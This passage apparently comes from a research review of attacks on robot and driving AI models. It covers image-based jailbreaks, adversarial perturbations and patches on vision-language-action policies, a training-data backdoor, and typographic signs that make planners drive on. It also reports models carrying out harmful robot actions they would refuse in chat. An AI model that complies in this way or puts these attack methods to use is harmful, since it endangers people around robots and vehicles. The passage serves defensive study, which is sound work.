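Later experiments isolate the effect of the output by testing the same models with different kinds of output. Sun, Leet and colleagues (*Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, October 2026) gave seven frontier models harmful instructions, first as text requests and then while the models controlled a simulated two-armed robot. In some versions the models wrote code, and in others they commanded hand positions or joint angles directly. The refusal rate fell from 73% for text requests to between 18% and 25% for robot control, even when the researchers told the models what the objects were. This is strong evidence that the problem seen in 2024 models persists in newer ones.

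The transcripts show several causes. Some models missed the hazard, some named it without working out the consequences, and some recognised it and acted anyway. Refusals often depended more on doubt about what an object was than on the harm of the action, so a model might refuse when it can't identify an object and carry out the same harmful action once it can.

Safety training on text can fail to carry over even when a model only marks an image and moves nothing. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026) built 15,401 pairs of harmful requests about images. One request in each pair asked for a written answer, and the other asked for a point or box on the image, the kind of output that tells a robot where to reach. Across five models, the average refusal rate was 31 to 59 percentage points lower when the request asked for a mark, depending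 on the type of harm. Adding safety rules to the models' standing instructions did not close the gap.

*Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) found a similar gap in five model families when a request took the form of a call to a software tool. To look for the cause, it examined the refusal direction, a pattern of internal activity that earlier research had found to accompany refusals in text. This direction only partly governs tool calls, which suggests that models learn refusal partly as a way of writing.

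Li and Zhao (2026) argue in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* that better training cannot solve this. In their view, a model can learn to recognise harmful text because the text itself is harmful, but whether an action is harmful depends on whether the user authorised it, which the text in front of the model doesn't show. Their argument fits the spoken "go" well, because the operator and the impostor use the same word. It fits less well when the danger is visible, such as a person in the road, and experiments on end-to-end policies suggest that training can help there.

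### Jailbreaks through images

Safety training on text can also fail when the harmful request arrives as a picture. In *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (May 2026), Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues tested this on six models that output text. Their visual cipher replaces each word of a harmful request with a symbol and supplies a picture that explains the symbols. For comparison, a text cipher replaces each word with a nonsense word and supplies a written key. The table gives attack success rates in percent, counting a request as successful if any of five attempts worked.

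| Model | Text cipher | Visual cipher |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.7 | 40.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7 | 8.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.3 | 97.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15.1 | 14.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 86.8 | 86.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 84.9 | 87.4 |

Only Claude Haiku 4.5 showed a large gap between the two ciphers. Even with a single attempt, the visual cipher succeeded more than three times as often as the text cipher (15.1% against 4.4%). On the other models, the visual cipher did about as well as the text cipher or slightly better. The text cipher already succeeded so often on Gemini 3 Flash and the Qwen models that the visual cipher had little room to do better.

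Another attack, which hid the forbidden idea in an analogy puzzle, reversed the pattern. The written puzzle worked better than the drawn one on all five models tested with both. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the written version succeeded 39.6% of the time and the drawn version 13.8%. Azulay and colleagues attribute this to the drawn puzzles being harder to understand, and they warn that such attacks may grow stronger as models get better at interpreting images. Their results support a gap between text and images for particular models and attacks, but don't show that safety training is always less effective on images.

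### Failing to notice harm, or failing to refuse it

Some researchers explain these failures by arguing that adding an image stops the model from noticing that the request is harmful. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* that the model recognises the harm, but the image moves its internal state away from refusal. A blank image can hardly disguise what the words ask for, yet adding one raised the jailbreak success rate of LLaVA-1.5-7B on one set of harmful requests by 28.13%.

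To measure the movement, they recorded the model's internal state h at a given layer, with and without the image. They also took the average state for requests the model refused, μ_ref, and for requests where the jailbreak worked, μ_jail. The shift towards jailbreak is then

s = (h_image+text − h_text) · d, where d = (μ_jail − μ_ref) / ‖μ_jail − μ_ref‖

The dot product keeps only the part of the image's effect that points from refusal towards jailbreak. In the middle and later layers, s was larger for successful jailbreaks than for refused requests, and close to zero for harmless inputs. Some of this follows from the definition of d, but the pattern also held on datasets and attacks that were not used to compute d. Subtracting the shift while the model ran made the model safer without harming its ordinary performance, which is better evidence that the shift helps cause jailbreaks.

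Wei and colleagues also point out that many jailbroken answers contained safety warnings. But most of their analysis used requests whose text was openly harmful, so the model could have detected the danger from the words alone. The evidence for the first explanation comes mainly from requests whose harm is only in the image. The two groups have partly studied different kinds of requests, so both could be right about the kind they studied. The new evidence also comes from three older open models.

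Azulay and colleagues report a preliminary result on harm that appears only in the image. They replaced a dangerous object with a harmless one but kept the surrounding scene. Inside Qwen3-VL-8B, words for the dangerous object remained prominent while the refusal signal weakened, which favours the second explanation. Sun and colleagues collected robot transcripts that contain examples of both.

For the stop-sign robot, the explanations apply to different attacks. If the sign is genuine and the attack is a spoken "go", a planner could fail in either way. If the attacker has altered the sign to read as "go", whether with computed markings or written words, only a failure to notice makes sense as an explanation.

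### Whether end-to-end policies have a refusal to bypass

Planners do refuse some harmful requests. The *AGENTSAFE* benchmark (Liu, Ying and colleagues, June 2025) tested five models as planners in simulated homes. None refused a harmless instruction. The models refused between 32% (Gemini 2.0 Flash) and 90% (GLM-4V-9B) of requests to harm a person, but most refused far less often when the target was the robot or the furniture.

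Liu, Ying and colleagues then applied six chatbot jailbreak methods. On average, refusals rose for four of the five models and fell only for GLM, although the paper says the methods significantly reduced refusals. Gemini's refusals of requests to harm a person, for example, rose from 32% to 55%. Every model produced complete harmful plans less often, with Gemini's rate dropping from 63% to 21%. As with the collected prompts in *BadRobot*, the jailbreak wording seems to have disrupted the models' planning more than it increased their compliance.

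End-to-end policies have few examples of refusal to learn from, because they mostly copy demonstrators, who rarely record themselves declining a task. In *HazardArena* (2026), policies trained only on safe tasks carried out unsafe ones almost as often as safe ones. π0 succeeded at 36% of safe tasks and 33% of unsafe ones, and VLA-Adapter, a smaller policy, succeeded at 25% and 22%. A policy that could refuse unsafe tasks would complete a much smaller share of them than of safe tasks.

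Attacks on these policies therefore tend to redirect them. *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* describes an attack that changes a few characters of an instruction so that it still reads as the original task but sends the robot to a different goal. Across nine VLA models in simulation, the attack succeeded in 82.8% to 97.5% of eligible episodes, with an average of 3.4 characters changed. It also worked on a real arm. Eligible episodes included only those in which the robot would have done the alternative task if asked directly, and the alternative goals were harmless, such as putting a bowl on a plate instead of a stove. The attack therefore bypassed no refusal, since both the original and the alternative tasks were permitted.

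The redirection study requires that direct requests work, which makes its results hard to compare with those of Xie and Alanwar. In their tests, OpenVLA-OFT almost never followed a swapped instruction in LIBERO's Object scenes. In the redirection study, the same model carried out 94.8% of the alternative tasks when asked, averaged over all four LIBERO groups. The choice of tasks may explain the difference. The attack would also be hard to carry out by voice, because it depends on odd spellings and speech-to-text normally writes ordinary words, but an attacker who can alter the transcript would avoid this problem.

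In *JailWAM* (April 2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues came closer to testing harmful requests. They studied world action models, which predict future images of the scene along with the robot's actions. They had language models write instructions that openly describe dangerous movements, such as high-speed collisions, and screened them for the ones that worked. In simulation, LingBot-VA moved unsafely in 84.2% of trials, compared with 1.6% under normal instructions. The 84.2% is made up of 62.0% "motion failure", the milder grade of hazard, and 22.2% "catastrophic risk".

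The same instructions had much less effect on π0.5, a VLA model, which moved unsafely in 5.0% of trials. Cosmos-Policy, a world action model in the same simulator, did so in 46.5%, all of them motion failures. Liu, Wang and colleagues say this proves that the weakness comes from predicting images, but it can't, because the two models differ in other ways and the researchers had selected the instructions for LingBot-VA. The 5.0% rate also doesn't show that π0.5 refuses anything. A policy that ignores unfamiliar instructions and performs its usual task would get the same score, and π0.5 often behaves that way in LIBERO.

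Developers can train an end-to-end policy to refuse unsafe tasks. When *HazardArena* added examples of refusing to the training data, π0's success on unsafe tasks fell from 33% to 4% and VLA-Adapter's from 22% to 1%, with no loss on safe tasks. This counts against Li and Zhao's claim that developers cannot put action safety into a model's weights. Training refusal by trial and error would be harder because, as Li, Yin and colleagues note, feedback from physical trials is expensive and unsafe exploration has physical consequences.

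A refusal learned in this way still depends on the policy recognising the hazard. This training might teach the stop-sign robot to ignore a spoken "go" when it sees a genuine stop sign. But if the sign itself looks like permission to go, the policy is unlikely to refuse, because it has no hazard to recognise.

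## Perturbed images and the stop sign read as go

An attacker can try to make a model misread a stop sign without writing anything legible on it. The change may look like faint noise or a meaningless sticker to a person, because the attacker chose it for its effect on the model's calculations. Researchers have repeatedly shown that such changes make robots fail at their tasks, but there is much less evidence that they can make a robot drive past a stop sign.

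### Why many small changes add up

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AttackVLA*, write a perturbed input in the standard form:

x′ = x + δ, with ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε

x is the original input and δ is the change. For images, researchers often use the version with p = ∞, in which ε is the most that any single pixel value may change. Image files usually store brightness as a number from 0 to 255, so ε = 4/255 allows a change of four levels, which is hard to see.

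Within that limit, the attacker searches for the δ that best serves a goal. In an untargeted attack, the goal is any wrong action. If f is the policy, ℓ the instruction and D a measure of how far apart two actions are, the attacker looks for

max D( f(x + δ, ℓ), a_correct )

In a targeted attack, the goal is one chosen action:

min D( f(x + δ, ℓ), a_chosen )

A delivery robot that swerves, freezes or reverses at the stop sign would satisfy the first goal, but the second requires it to drive over the line.

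A toy model shows why a small ε can be enough. Suppose a model chooses between "go" and "stop" by multiplying each of 1,000 image features by a weight and adding the results. The total, s, is the score for "go" minus the score for "stop", and the probability of "go" is 1/(1 + e^(−s)). With a real stop sign in view, s is −2.0 and the probability of "go" is 0.12.

The attacker may shift each feature by at most 0.05. The best attack raises every feature that has a positive weight and lowers every feature that has a negative one. If each weight has a size of 0.05, each shift adds 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 to the score, and all 1,000 together add 2.5. The score rises to 0.5 and the probability of "go" to 0.62.

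Random noise of the same size would have almost no effect, because the shifts would mostly cancel out. They would typically add up to about 0.0025 × √1,000, or 0.08, which would move the probability of "go" by about 0.01. A good experiment therefore compares a computed perturbation with random noise. If both make the robot fail equally often, computing the perturbation did not help the attacker.

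The toy model leaves out several difficulties. A real network is not a weighted sum, so the best direction for each shift changes with the image, and the attacker has to keep recalculating it. The toy model also has only two actions, so anything that counts against "stop" counts in favour of "go". A real policy has many possible movements, and one that no longer stops might swerve instead of driving on.

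The toy attacker can also change every feature, but a person with stickers can change only the sign. If the sign supplies 100 of the 1,000 features, the same small shifts add 0.25 to the score, and the probability of "go" rises only to 0.15. To add the full 2.5, the attacker would have to shift each of those 100 features by 0.5, ten times as much.

An adversarial patch is a computed pattern that replaces a small area of the picture, usually with no limit on how much the new pixels may differ from the originals. People can see the patch, but they may take it for graffiti or an advertisement.

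### How sensitive current policies are

*ADVLA* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) measured how small changes across the whole image affect OpenVLA, a policy from 2024. With clean images, OpenVLA failed 23.5% of LIBERO's simulated tasks. Its failure rate rose to 39.2% with ε at 2/255, 90.7% at 4/255 and 100% at 8/255. Random noise of the same sizes kept the rate at about 24 to 25%, so the direction of the change mattered far more than its size, as in the toy model.

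Newer policies can be just as sensitive. Pan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Flow-Matching Embodied Policies with Trajectory-Coupled Adversarial Perturbations*, attacked π0.5 with full access to its weights. With ε at 3/255, π0.5 failed almost every time. At 1/255, a single brightness level, its success rate still fell by 38 percentage points. π0.5 builds each movement in several steps, and the attack targeted all of them. A version that targeted only the finished movement lowered success by 17 points. Pan and colleagues tested one policy on a few simulated tasks and do not extend the results to other models.

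Both attacks recompute the change to the image as the robot moves, so neither could work as a sticker. *ADVLA* does this for every image, and the attack on π0.5 does it each time the policy plans new movements. The attacker would have to alter each image after the camera records it and before the model receives it, which requires access to the robot's internal messages. These experiments therefore measure how fragile the models are, but provide little evidence about what a passer-by could do.

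### From distorted features to a wrong movement

A patch can stay the same while the robot moves, so it is a better guide to physical attacks. *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Embedding Disruption Patch Attack (EDPA), which requires the weights of the model's encoders but not those of the language backbone.

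EDPA works at the point where the picture meets the instruction. Let p_i be the token for region i of the picture and w_j the token for word j of the instruction. The cosine similarity cos(p_i, w_j) measures how closely the two point in the same direction. If the patch changes p_i to p′_i, the average disturbance over N regions and M words is

(1/NM) Σ_i Σ_j | cos(p_i, w_j) − cos(p′_i, w_j) |

The attacker computes a patch that makes this disturbance large and moves the picture's tokens far from their original values. The calculation doesn't involve any action. The patch still affects the arm's movement because it distorts the backbone's match between, say, the word "bowl" and the part of the picture that shows the bowl, which leads the action decoder to send the arm to the wrong place. The next picture shows the arm out of position with the patch still in view, so the errors can build up.

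The table gives average failure rates in percent over LIBERO's four groups of tasks. The patch covered about 5% of the image.

| Policy | No patch | Random patch | EDPA patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA (2024) | 25.3 | 46.7 | 100.0 |
| OpenVLA with a retrained image encoder | 26.8 | 27.2 | 65.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT (2025) | 2.8 | 14.3 | 64.8 |
| π0 (2024) | 14.7 | 19.4 | 46.1 |

The random patch accounts for part of the damage to OpenVLA, perhaps because any strange object in view confuses the model. OpenVLA-OFT and π0 also use a camera on the robot's wrist, and Xu, Koh and colleagues gave each camera its own patch, placed separately. One printed patch seen by both cameras might do less damage.

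The second row shows their defence, which retrained the image encoder to produce nearly the same tokens with or without a patch in view, while keeping its output on clean images close to the original. This cut the failure rate under EDPA by about a third and raised failures on clean images by only 1.5 percentage points. It also helped against two earlier patch attacks, reducing failures from 97.4% to 78.3% for one and 61.4% for the other. But the retrained policy still failed 91.2% of LIBERO's long tasks under EDPA.

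*When Alignment Fails* (Yan, Xie and colleagues, 2025) presents VLA-Fool, a set of attacks on the instruction, the image or both, and tests it on OpenVLA in LIBERO. Patches on the robot's arm made every task fail. Patches that resembled objects on the table caused failure rates of 64% to 95%, depending on the group of tasks. Perturbing the image and the instruction together to break the match between them caused average failure rates of 95.6% to 100%.

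VLA-Fool's combined attack makes the image and the instruction stop matching so that the robot can't work out what to do. An attacker who pairs an altered stop sign with a spoken "go" also uses both inputs, but wants them to agree on the wrong action.

The smaller effects in VLA-Fool are hard to interpret because it reports no failure rate without an attack and used only five trials per task. With one kind of random noise, failure rates were 21% on the Spatial tasks and 19% on the Goal tasks. The noise may have had little effect, since OpenVLA's failure rates with clean images in *ADVLA* were 15% on Spatial and 21% on Goal. For speckle noise, VLA-Fool reports an average failure rate of 83.3% in its text but 53.8% in its table.

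### Any failure, or a chosen action

Most of these experiments count any failed task as a success for the attacker. *AttackVLA* shows this clearly by running several earlier image attacks on the same three policies. The table gives average success rates in percent on LIBERO.

| Attack | What counts as success | OpenVLA | SpatialVLA | π0-fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UADA | The task fails | 100.0 | 39.5 | not tested |
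| UPA | The task fails | 94.2 | 43.6 | not tested |
| TMA | The task fails | 100.0 | 54.7 | 24.8 |
| FreezeVLA | The arm stays still | 95.4 | 73.3 | 59.8 |

UADA, UPA and TMA are patches. FreezeVLA, the most effective of the four on the two newer policies, alters the image so that the policy ignores its instruction and does not move. This is the opposite of making a robot drive through a stop sign, although a robot that freezes halfway across a road is also in danger.

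Much of the research uses OpenVLA, the weakest of these policies, so the near-total failure rates in those studies are a poor guide to newer models. It is unclear why OpenVLA is weaker. Li, Zhao and colleagues blame its simple method of turning movements into tokens, which sorts each movement into one of 256 bins. Xu, Koh and colleagues blame its training on pictures taken mainly from one outside viewpoint. The policies differ in both respects and in others, so neither comparison shows which difference is responsible.

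*AttackVLA* concludes that existing attacks could disrupt or freeze a VLA model but could not make it carry out a long sequence of movements chosen by the attacker. Its own method, BackdoorVLA, did this in 58.4% of simulated trials, but only after the attacker had added false examples to the training data, which someone who can only alter a stop sign can't do. A newer attack, described earlier, steers policies to a chosen goal by changing a few characters of the instruction, but it does not alter the image.

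The benchmark also includes a rare test with a printed patch. A real robot arm controlled by π0-fast failed its task in 42.5% of trials with the TMA patch in view. *AttackVLA* describes this as evidence that the attack works in the real world, but gives no failure rate for the same policy without the patch. The nearest comparison is the BackdoorVLA copies of π0-fast, which failed 40% of tasks when the attacker did nothing. If the original policy was about as reliable, the printed patch had almost no effect.

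### Whether an altered stop sign makes a model drive on

The running example has a precedent in a 2018 study, in which Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and an image classifier labelled it as a speed-limit sign. The classifier made this mistake in every photograph taken in the laboratory and in 84.8% of the video frames filmed from a moving car. However, it only labelled the sign and did not take instructions or control a vehicle.

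Most of the driving studies below, from 2025 and 2026, test models that use language. None shows an altered stop sign alone making a VLA model keep driving. A direct test may well exist, since the research is spread across many small benchmarks, but the well-documented result is general failure.

Guo, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *PhysPatch*, tested a similar attack in the opposite direction, computing patches that made general-purpose models report a stop sign where there was none. The patches covered about 1% of each image, and the researchers had removed every image that already contained a stop sign. Across 992 street scenes, the attack succeeded on 40.3% of images with GPT-4o, 26.1% with GPT-4.1 and 14.5% with Claude Sonnet 4. When the researchers asked what the car should do next, GPT-4o chose an action because of the imaginary sign in 37.4% of cases. All of these models have since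 been superseded, and they answered in text without controlling a car.

This shows that a small patch can change how a planner interprets the road and, as a result, which action it chooses. But hiding a stop sign is a different task from making the planner detect one that isn't there, because the attacker has to overcome the evidence of a red octagon that is still in view.

The closest match is *VLA-RISK*, a benchmark of 296 scenarios with robot arms and cars, submitted to a 2026 machine-learning conference. It places readable words over images, so it tests false labels rather than computed noise. One example puts the word "go" over a scene in which a car should stop. The driving model was OpenEMMA, which writes out its reasoning and then predicts the car's path, so it is between a planner and an end-to-end policy.

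Words that contradicted the right action increased the average distance between the predicted path and the recorded one from 1.09 to 1.44 metres. The benchmark gives this attack a success rate of 66.7%, counting an attack as successful if the path error grew by more than a set tolerance. A slight drift to one side could therefore count as a success, just as running a stop sign could. The images came from recordings, so no car followed the predicted paths. The benchmark lists between 100 and 600 episodes for each attack, but all six of its driving rates are multiples of one ninth, so the number of cases may be small.

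*VLA-RISK* also concludes that attacks on instructions are more damaging than attacks on images, with average success rates of 64.0% and 38.9%. For the robot arms, though, it defines the two rates in opposite ways:

image attacks: (SR_clean − SR_attacked) / SR_clean

instruction attacks: SR_attacked / SR_clean

An image attack scores well when it lowers the robot's success rate (SR), but an instruction attack, which makes the instruction impossible to follow, scores well when the robot still succeeds. On one set of tasks, labels in the image cut OpenVLA's success rate from 82% to 39%, for an attack success rate of 52.4%. Impossible instructions cut it only from 82% to 71%, yet their attack success rate was 86.6%. An instruction attack would score 100% against a policy that ignored its instructions completely, and OpenVLA's successor ignores them in many scenes. The comparison therefore does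 not show whether altering the sign or injecting a command is the stronger attack.

Other studies test driving more directly but with different goals. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) placed patches in a driving simulator where the model's commands moved the car. The driving agents it attacked output vehicle controls and were not language models, and the patches were meant to stop the car or steer it off course. *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Vision Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) suggests sticking patches on traffic signs as one way to carry out its attack, but the attack is mainly meant to cause any wrong answer or dangerous behaviour.

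*Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models* (Bin Jahlan, Alhothali and Alhothali, 2026) describes, in its review of this research, another attack that may be more relevant. The attack, ADVEDM, adds or removes selected objects in the model's understanding of a scene and leaves the rest intact, so that the model produces a valid but wrong action. Removing a stop sign this way would produce the result the attacker wants.

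The stop-sign attack is plausibly easier than the failure to control robot arms suggests. If the robot keeps moving by default, the attacker doesn't need to teach it a new sequence of movements, and making the sign unrecognisable may be enough. This assumes that the sign is the robot's only cue to stop. The robot could still stop if its map shows a junction, or if it detects a line on the road or an approaching car.

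As described earlier, the driving model Dolphins agreed to accelerate past a genuine stop sign when researchers asked it to. An attacker would not need to alter the sign to exploit a model like that.

### Distance and viewing angle

A stop sign takes up much less of the picture than the patches in most robot experiments. An American stop sign is usually about 76 centimetres wide. In a square image with a 90-degree field of view, a sign about 1.5 metres away would fill 5% of the picture, the same share as the EDPA patch. At 10 metres it would fill about 0.12%. A robot travelling at the Coco 2's top speed of 13 miles per hour would cover the distance between those points in about 1.5 seconds, so by the time the sign filled as much of the picture as the patches in the experiments, the robot might be too close to stop in time.

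The comparison somewhat understates the attacker's chances, because the attacker only has to change how the model reads the sign, not disrupt a whole task. The changes are also on a part of the image that a driving model should attend to. But fine details blur at a distance, and the robot has to decide while the sign is still small in the camera image.

Viewing angle and lighting change the pixels as well. To allow for this, attackers compute a pattern that works on average over many simulated views:

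max E_t [ J( f( t(x + δ), ℓ ) ) ]

Here t is a random change of angle, position or brightness, J measures how well the result achieves the attacker's goal, and E_t is the average over those changes. A pattern designed to work in many views is usually less effective in any one of them than a pattern made for that view alone.

Guo and colleagues used this method and then printed their patches for ten real street scenes. The table shows how many scenes the attack worked in.

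| Model | Patch added to the image file | Printed patch, photographed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 90B | 5 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 | 2 |

The printed patches worked less often on every model. Ten scenes are too few to measure the drop precisely, and the tests covered only slight changes in lighting and viewpoint.

*Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports camouflage patterns that produced wrong driving commands in several models and kept working as viewpoints and conditions changed. Like EDPA, the attack targets the model's internal features rather than a particular answer. This may help it work from different viewpoints, but it also makes the attack less suited to producing a specific command such as "go".

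### Repeated frames

A robot sees the sign many times as it approaches. If an altered sign produced "go" with a probability of 0.62 at each decision, as in the toy model, and the decisions were independent, the chance of five "go" decisions in a row would be 0.62⁵, or about 9%. But successive pictures of the sign look alike, so the errors are probably correlated. If the model always repeated its first reading, the chance would stay at 62%. Repeated decisions can also help the attacker, since a robot that stops correctly might later misread the sign and start moving again.

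Bin Jahlan and colleagues perturbed traffic videos in two stages, first altering important objects in selected frames and then disrupting how the model connects each frame with the next. On one set of driving videos, adding the second stage raised the attack success rate from 64.7% to 96.5% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general-purpose model, and from 37.6% to 47.1% for Dolphins.

They counted an attack as successful when the model's written description shared too few words with its original description. A harmless rewording could count as a success, and so could a description that still mentioned the stop sign. The attack also changed the video file itself, so the results don't show that a fixed pattern on a sign would have a growing effect as the robot came closer.

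### Attacks without access to the model

An attacker who doesn't have the robot's model can compute a patch on a similar public model and hope that it transfers, which is more likely if the two models share parts. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Bin Jahlan et al., 2026) found that physical patches transferred well between three driving models, especially when the models used the same family of image encoder.

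For robot arms, Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Hijack*, computed one patch on a copy of OpenVLA trained for LIBERO's Spatial tasks, then tested it in simulation on 11 other policies. The average failure rate was 61.6%, compared with 37.5% for the best older patch. Failure rates varied widely between models, as the following percentages show.

| Policies attacked | No patch | VLA-Hijack patch |
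|---|---|---|
| Three other copies of OpenVLA | 28.7 | 99.9 |
| Four copies of UniVLA | 5.1 | 73.6 |
| Four copies of CronusVLA | 8.3 | 21.1 |

The patch transferred almost perfectly to the same kind of model but only weakly to CronusVLA. CronusVLA uses several frames at once, which might make it harder to attack, but its other differences from OpenVLA could also explain the weak transfer.

Fu and colleagues attribute the transfer to the policies' shared need to find their own arm in the picture before planning a movement. Their patch suppresses the features of the real arm and imitates them elsewhere, so the policy plans from the wrong starting point. Even an ordinary picture of a robot arm raised the failure rate on the original OpenVLA copy from 16.0% to 66.2%. Xu, Koh and colleagues had already noticed that their EDPA patches resembled robot arms, although they had not optimized for that.

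A delivery robot usually has no arm in view, so this weakness may not apply to it. An attacker would need another feature that driving models share. The models' response to stop signs is an obvious candidate, but *VLA-Hijack* did not test it.

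## Readable signs and labels that the model takes as orders

The computed patches described above often failed to transfer to other models because each one exploited the calculations of a particular network. Most current vision-language models can read, so an attacker can avoid that problem by using written words, such as the word "go" taped next to a stop sign. This takes no computation and no access to the robot's model. Whether the robot then drives on depends on how its model treats words in an image.

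### One word, two effects

Researchers call an attack with legible text in the scene a typographic attack. Goh (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, described it in CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. CLIP turns a picture I into one vector and each candidate label c into another, then picks the label whose vector points in the most similar direction:

label = argmax_c cos( E_image(I), E_text(c) )

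OpenAI found that some internal units in its CLIP model respond both to a thing and to symbols for it. A handwritten label therefore moves the picture's vector towards the vector for the written word, and CLIP may name the object after its label. *Not What You Asked For* (Iranmanesh and Liu, 2026) cites a test of 99 vision-language models in which handwritten labels lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points on average, with drops of about 3 to 66 points for individual models.

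*QuISE* (2026), a paper on defending against these attacks, separates text that a model takes as evidence about the picture from text that it follows as an instruction. The second effect requires a language backbone. CLIP doesn't carry out instructions, so it can make only the first mistake, but a vision-language planner can make both. If someone tapes "go" next to a stop sign, the planner might fail to recognise the sign, which better perception could fix. Or it might recognise the sign and obey the added word anyway, which better perception couldn't fix.

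Putting an instruction in a picture can make a model less likely to follow it. In *Reading Between the Pixels*, Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026) gave four chat models 1,000 harmful requests, both as typed text and as pictures of text. GPT-4o complied with 35.6% of the typed requests but at most 7.7% of the pictures. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 46.6% and 21.6%. Mistral-Large-3 and Qwen3-VL-4B complied at similar rates in both forms. The researchers told the models to follow the instructions in the image, which a robot's developer would be unlikely to do.

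The same study found that very small lettering had much less effect. Compliance rose quickly once the letters became readable, and larger letters then made little difference. This suggests that a sign's words start to affect an approaching robot at a certain distance rather than gradually. Compliance also rose as the vector for the picture came closer to the vector for the typed text, with correlations between vector distance and compliance of −0.71 to −0.93 across twelve letter sizes. But vector distance and compliance both depend on whether the letters are readable, so the correlation may simply reflect legibility.

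Hidden pixel changes exploit an error in the encoder, and a developer can train the encoder to produce nearly the same output with or without them. Readable signs work because the model can read, which the developer wants it to do. A delivery robot that ignored all writing would be harder to fool, but it would also miss house numbers and road closure notices.

### How CHAI searches for a sign

*SceneTAP* (Cao, Xing and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to plan misleading text for a scene and a natural-looking place to put it. Each plan was made for one picture and aimed to change a model's answer about it. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025), short for "command hijacking against embodied AI", extended the idea to models that choose a robot's actions.

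CHAI's attacker can show a sign to the robot's camera, knows the planner's system prompt (its standing instructions), and can query the model without seeing its weights. The attacker looks for one sign that works in as many pictures of a scene as possible:

max_π Σ_i 1[ f(p, g(I_i, π)) = y_i ]

f is the planner, p is its prompt and I_i is the i-th picture. π describes the sign, including both its words and its appearance, and g places the sign in the picture. y_i is the answer the attacker wants, and 1[·] equals 1 if the planner gives that answer and 0 otherwise. The sum therefore counts the pictures in which the sign works. Because there are too many possible phrases to try, a language model first proposes a short list, and a search then tests combinations of phrase and appearance.

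One of Burbano and colleagues' examples shows why they search over both the wording and the colours of a sign. In a street scene with pedestrians crossing, GPT-4o correctly decided to stop, even though a sign read "Proceed". When they changed the sign's colours but kept the word, GPT-4o decided to proceed. This is one scene, and the model's answers vary between runs, so the example alone can't show how much colour matters.

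In a drone-landing task, the attack on GPT-4o succeeded 6.3% of the time with optimised colours but a poorly chosen phrase, 25.5% with phrases from the short list in plain colours, and 72.8% with the full search. The phrase also mattered more than the colours in the other tasks. The gain from colour may be smaller than it looks, since the plain-colour test apparently used every phrase on the list, while the full search could pick the best one.

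Designing a sign for several pictures also made it work better on new ones. Signs made for a single landing picture succeeded in 84.4% of the pictures they were made for, but in only 48.4% of new ones. The shared sign succeeded in 72.8% of the pictures it was made for and 71.4% of new ones. The figures for new pictures are more realistic, because a person who puts up a sign can't know exactly where the robot will be when it takes a picture.

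### Results on drones, cars and a small robot

Burbano and colleagues tested GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 8B, a smaller open model, on three tasks. In the landing task, the planner chose between an empty roof and a crowded one. In CloudTrack, a drone system, the planner decided whether a car was the police car the drone was looking for. In DriveLM, the planner answered a series of questions about pictures from a car's cameras and then chose an action. The table shows the percentage of trials in which the planner gave the attacker's chosen answer. "Known" pictures are those used to design the sign.

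| Task and model | Known, no sign | Known, SceneTAP | Known, CHAI | New, no sign | New, CHAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing, GPT-4o | 0.0 | 6.3 | 72.8 | 0.0 | 71.4 |
| Landing, InternVL | 15.5 | 26.5 | 66.4 | 21.9 | 52.2 |
| CloudTrack, GPT-4o | 0.0 | 77.0 | 92.0 | 0.0 | 91.0 |
| CloudTrack, InternVL | 14.5 | 42.5 | 92.5 | 15.0 | 66.5 |
| DriveLM, GPT-4o | 6.2 | 55.7 | 81.8 | 2.1 | 81.9 |
| DriveLM, InternVL | 29.4 | 47.7 | 54.7 | 33.1 | 51.3 |

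The paper's introduction gives a higher top rate for CloudTrack, 95.5%, which doesn't match the paper's results table. Slides that Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2026) presented on *CHAI* give 92%.

On new driving pictures, InternVL chose the attacker's action a third of the time when there was no sign, so CHAI added only about 18 percentage points. GPT-4o rarely chose that action without a sign, so nearly all of its 81.9% rate is due to the sign. Burbano and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's greater vulnerability to its better reading. If they are right, improving a model's reading could make this attack stronger unless the developer also changes how the model treats what it reads.

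SceneTAP is a weak baseline for these tasks because it wasn't designed to control a robot's actions. The comparison with computed patches is also loose, because the patch tests used a third model, LLaVA-1.6. In those tests, a patch covering 5.5% of the picture succeeded in 10% of landing trials, and one covering 64% succeeded in 40%. These results fit the view that words are more practical than patches against planners, but a direct comparison would need to use the same model.

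In a physical test, the team put a second robot in front of a small robotic car, so the right decision was to stop. Without a sign, GPT-4o told the car to proceed in 4.3% of trials. A printed sign raised this rate to 87.8% when placed on the second robot and 92.5% when placed beside it. For InternVL, the rate rose from 17.4% to 54.3% and 42.1%, respectively. The trials seem to have scored the models' decisions on photographs from the car's camera, not actual collisions. The team also didn't test a harmless sign, which would have separated the effect of the words from that of an unfamiliar object.

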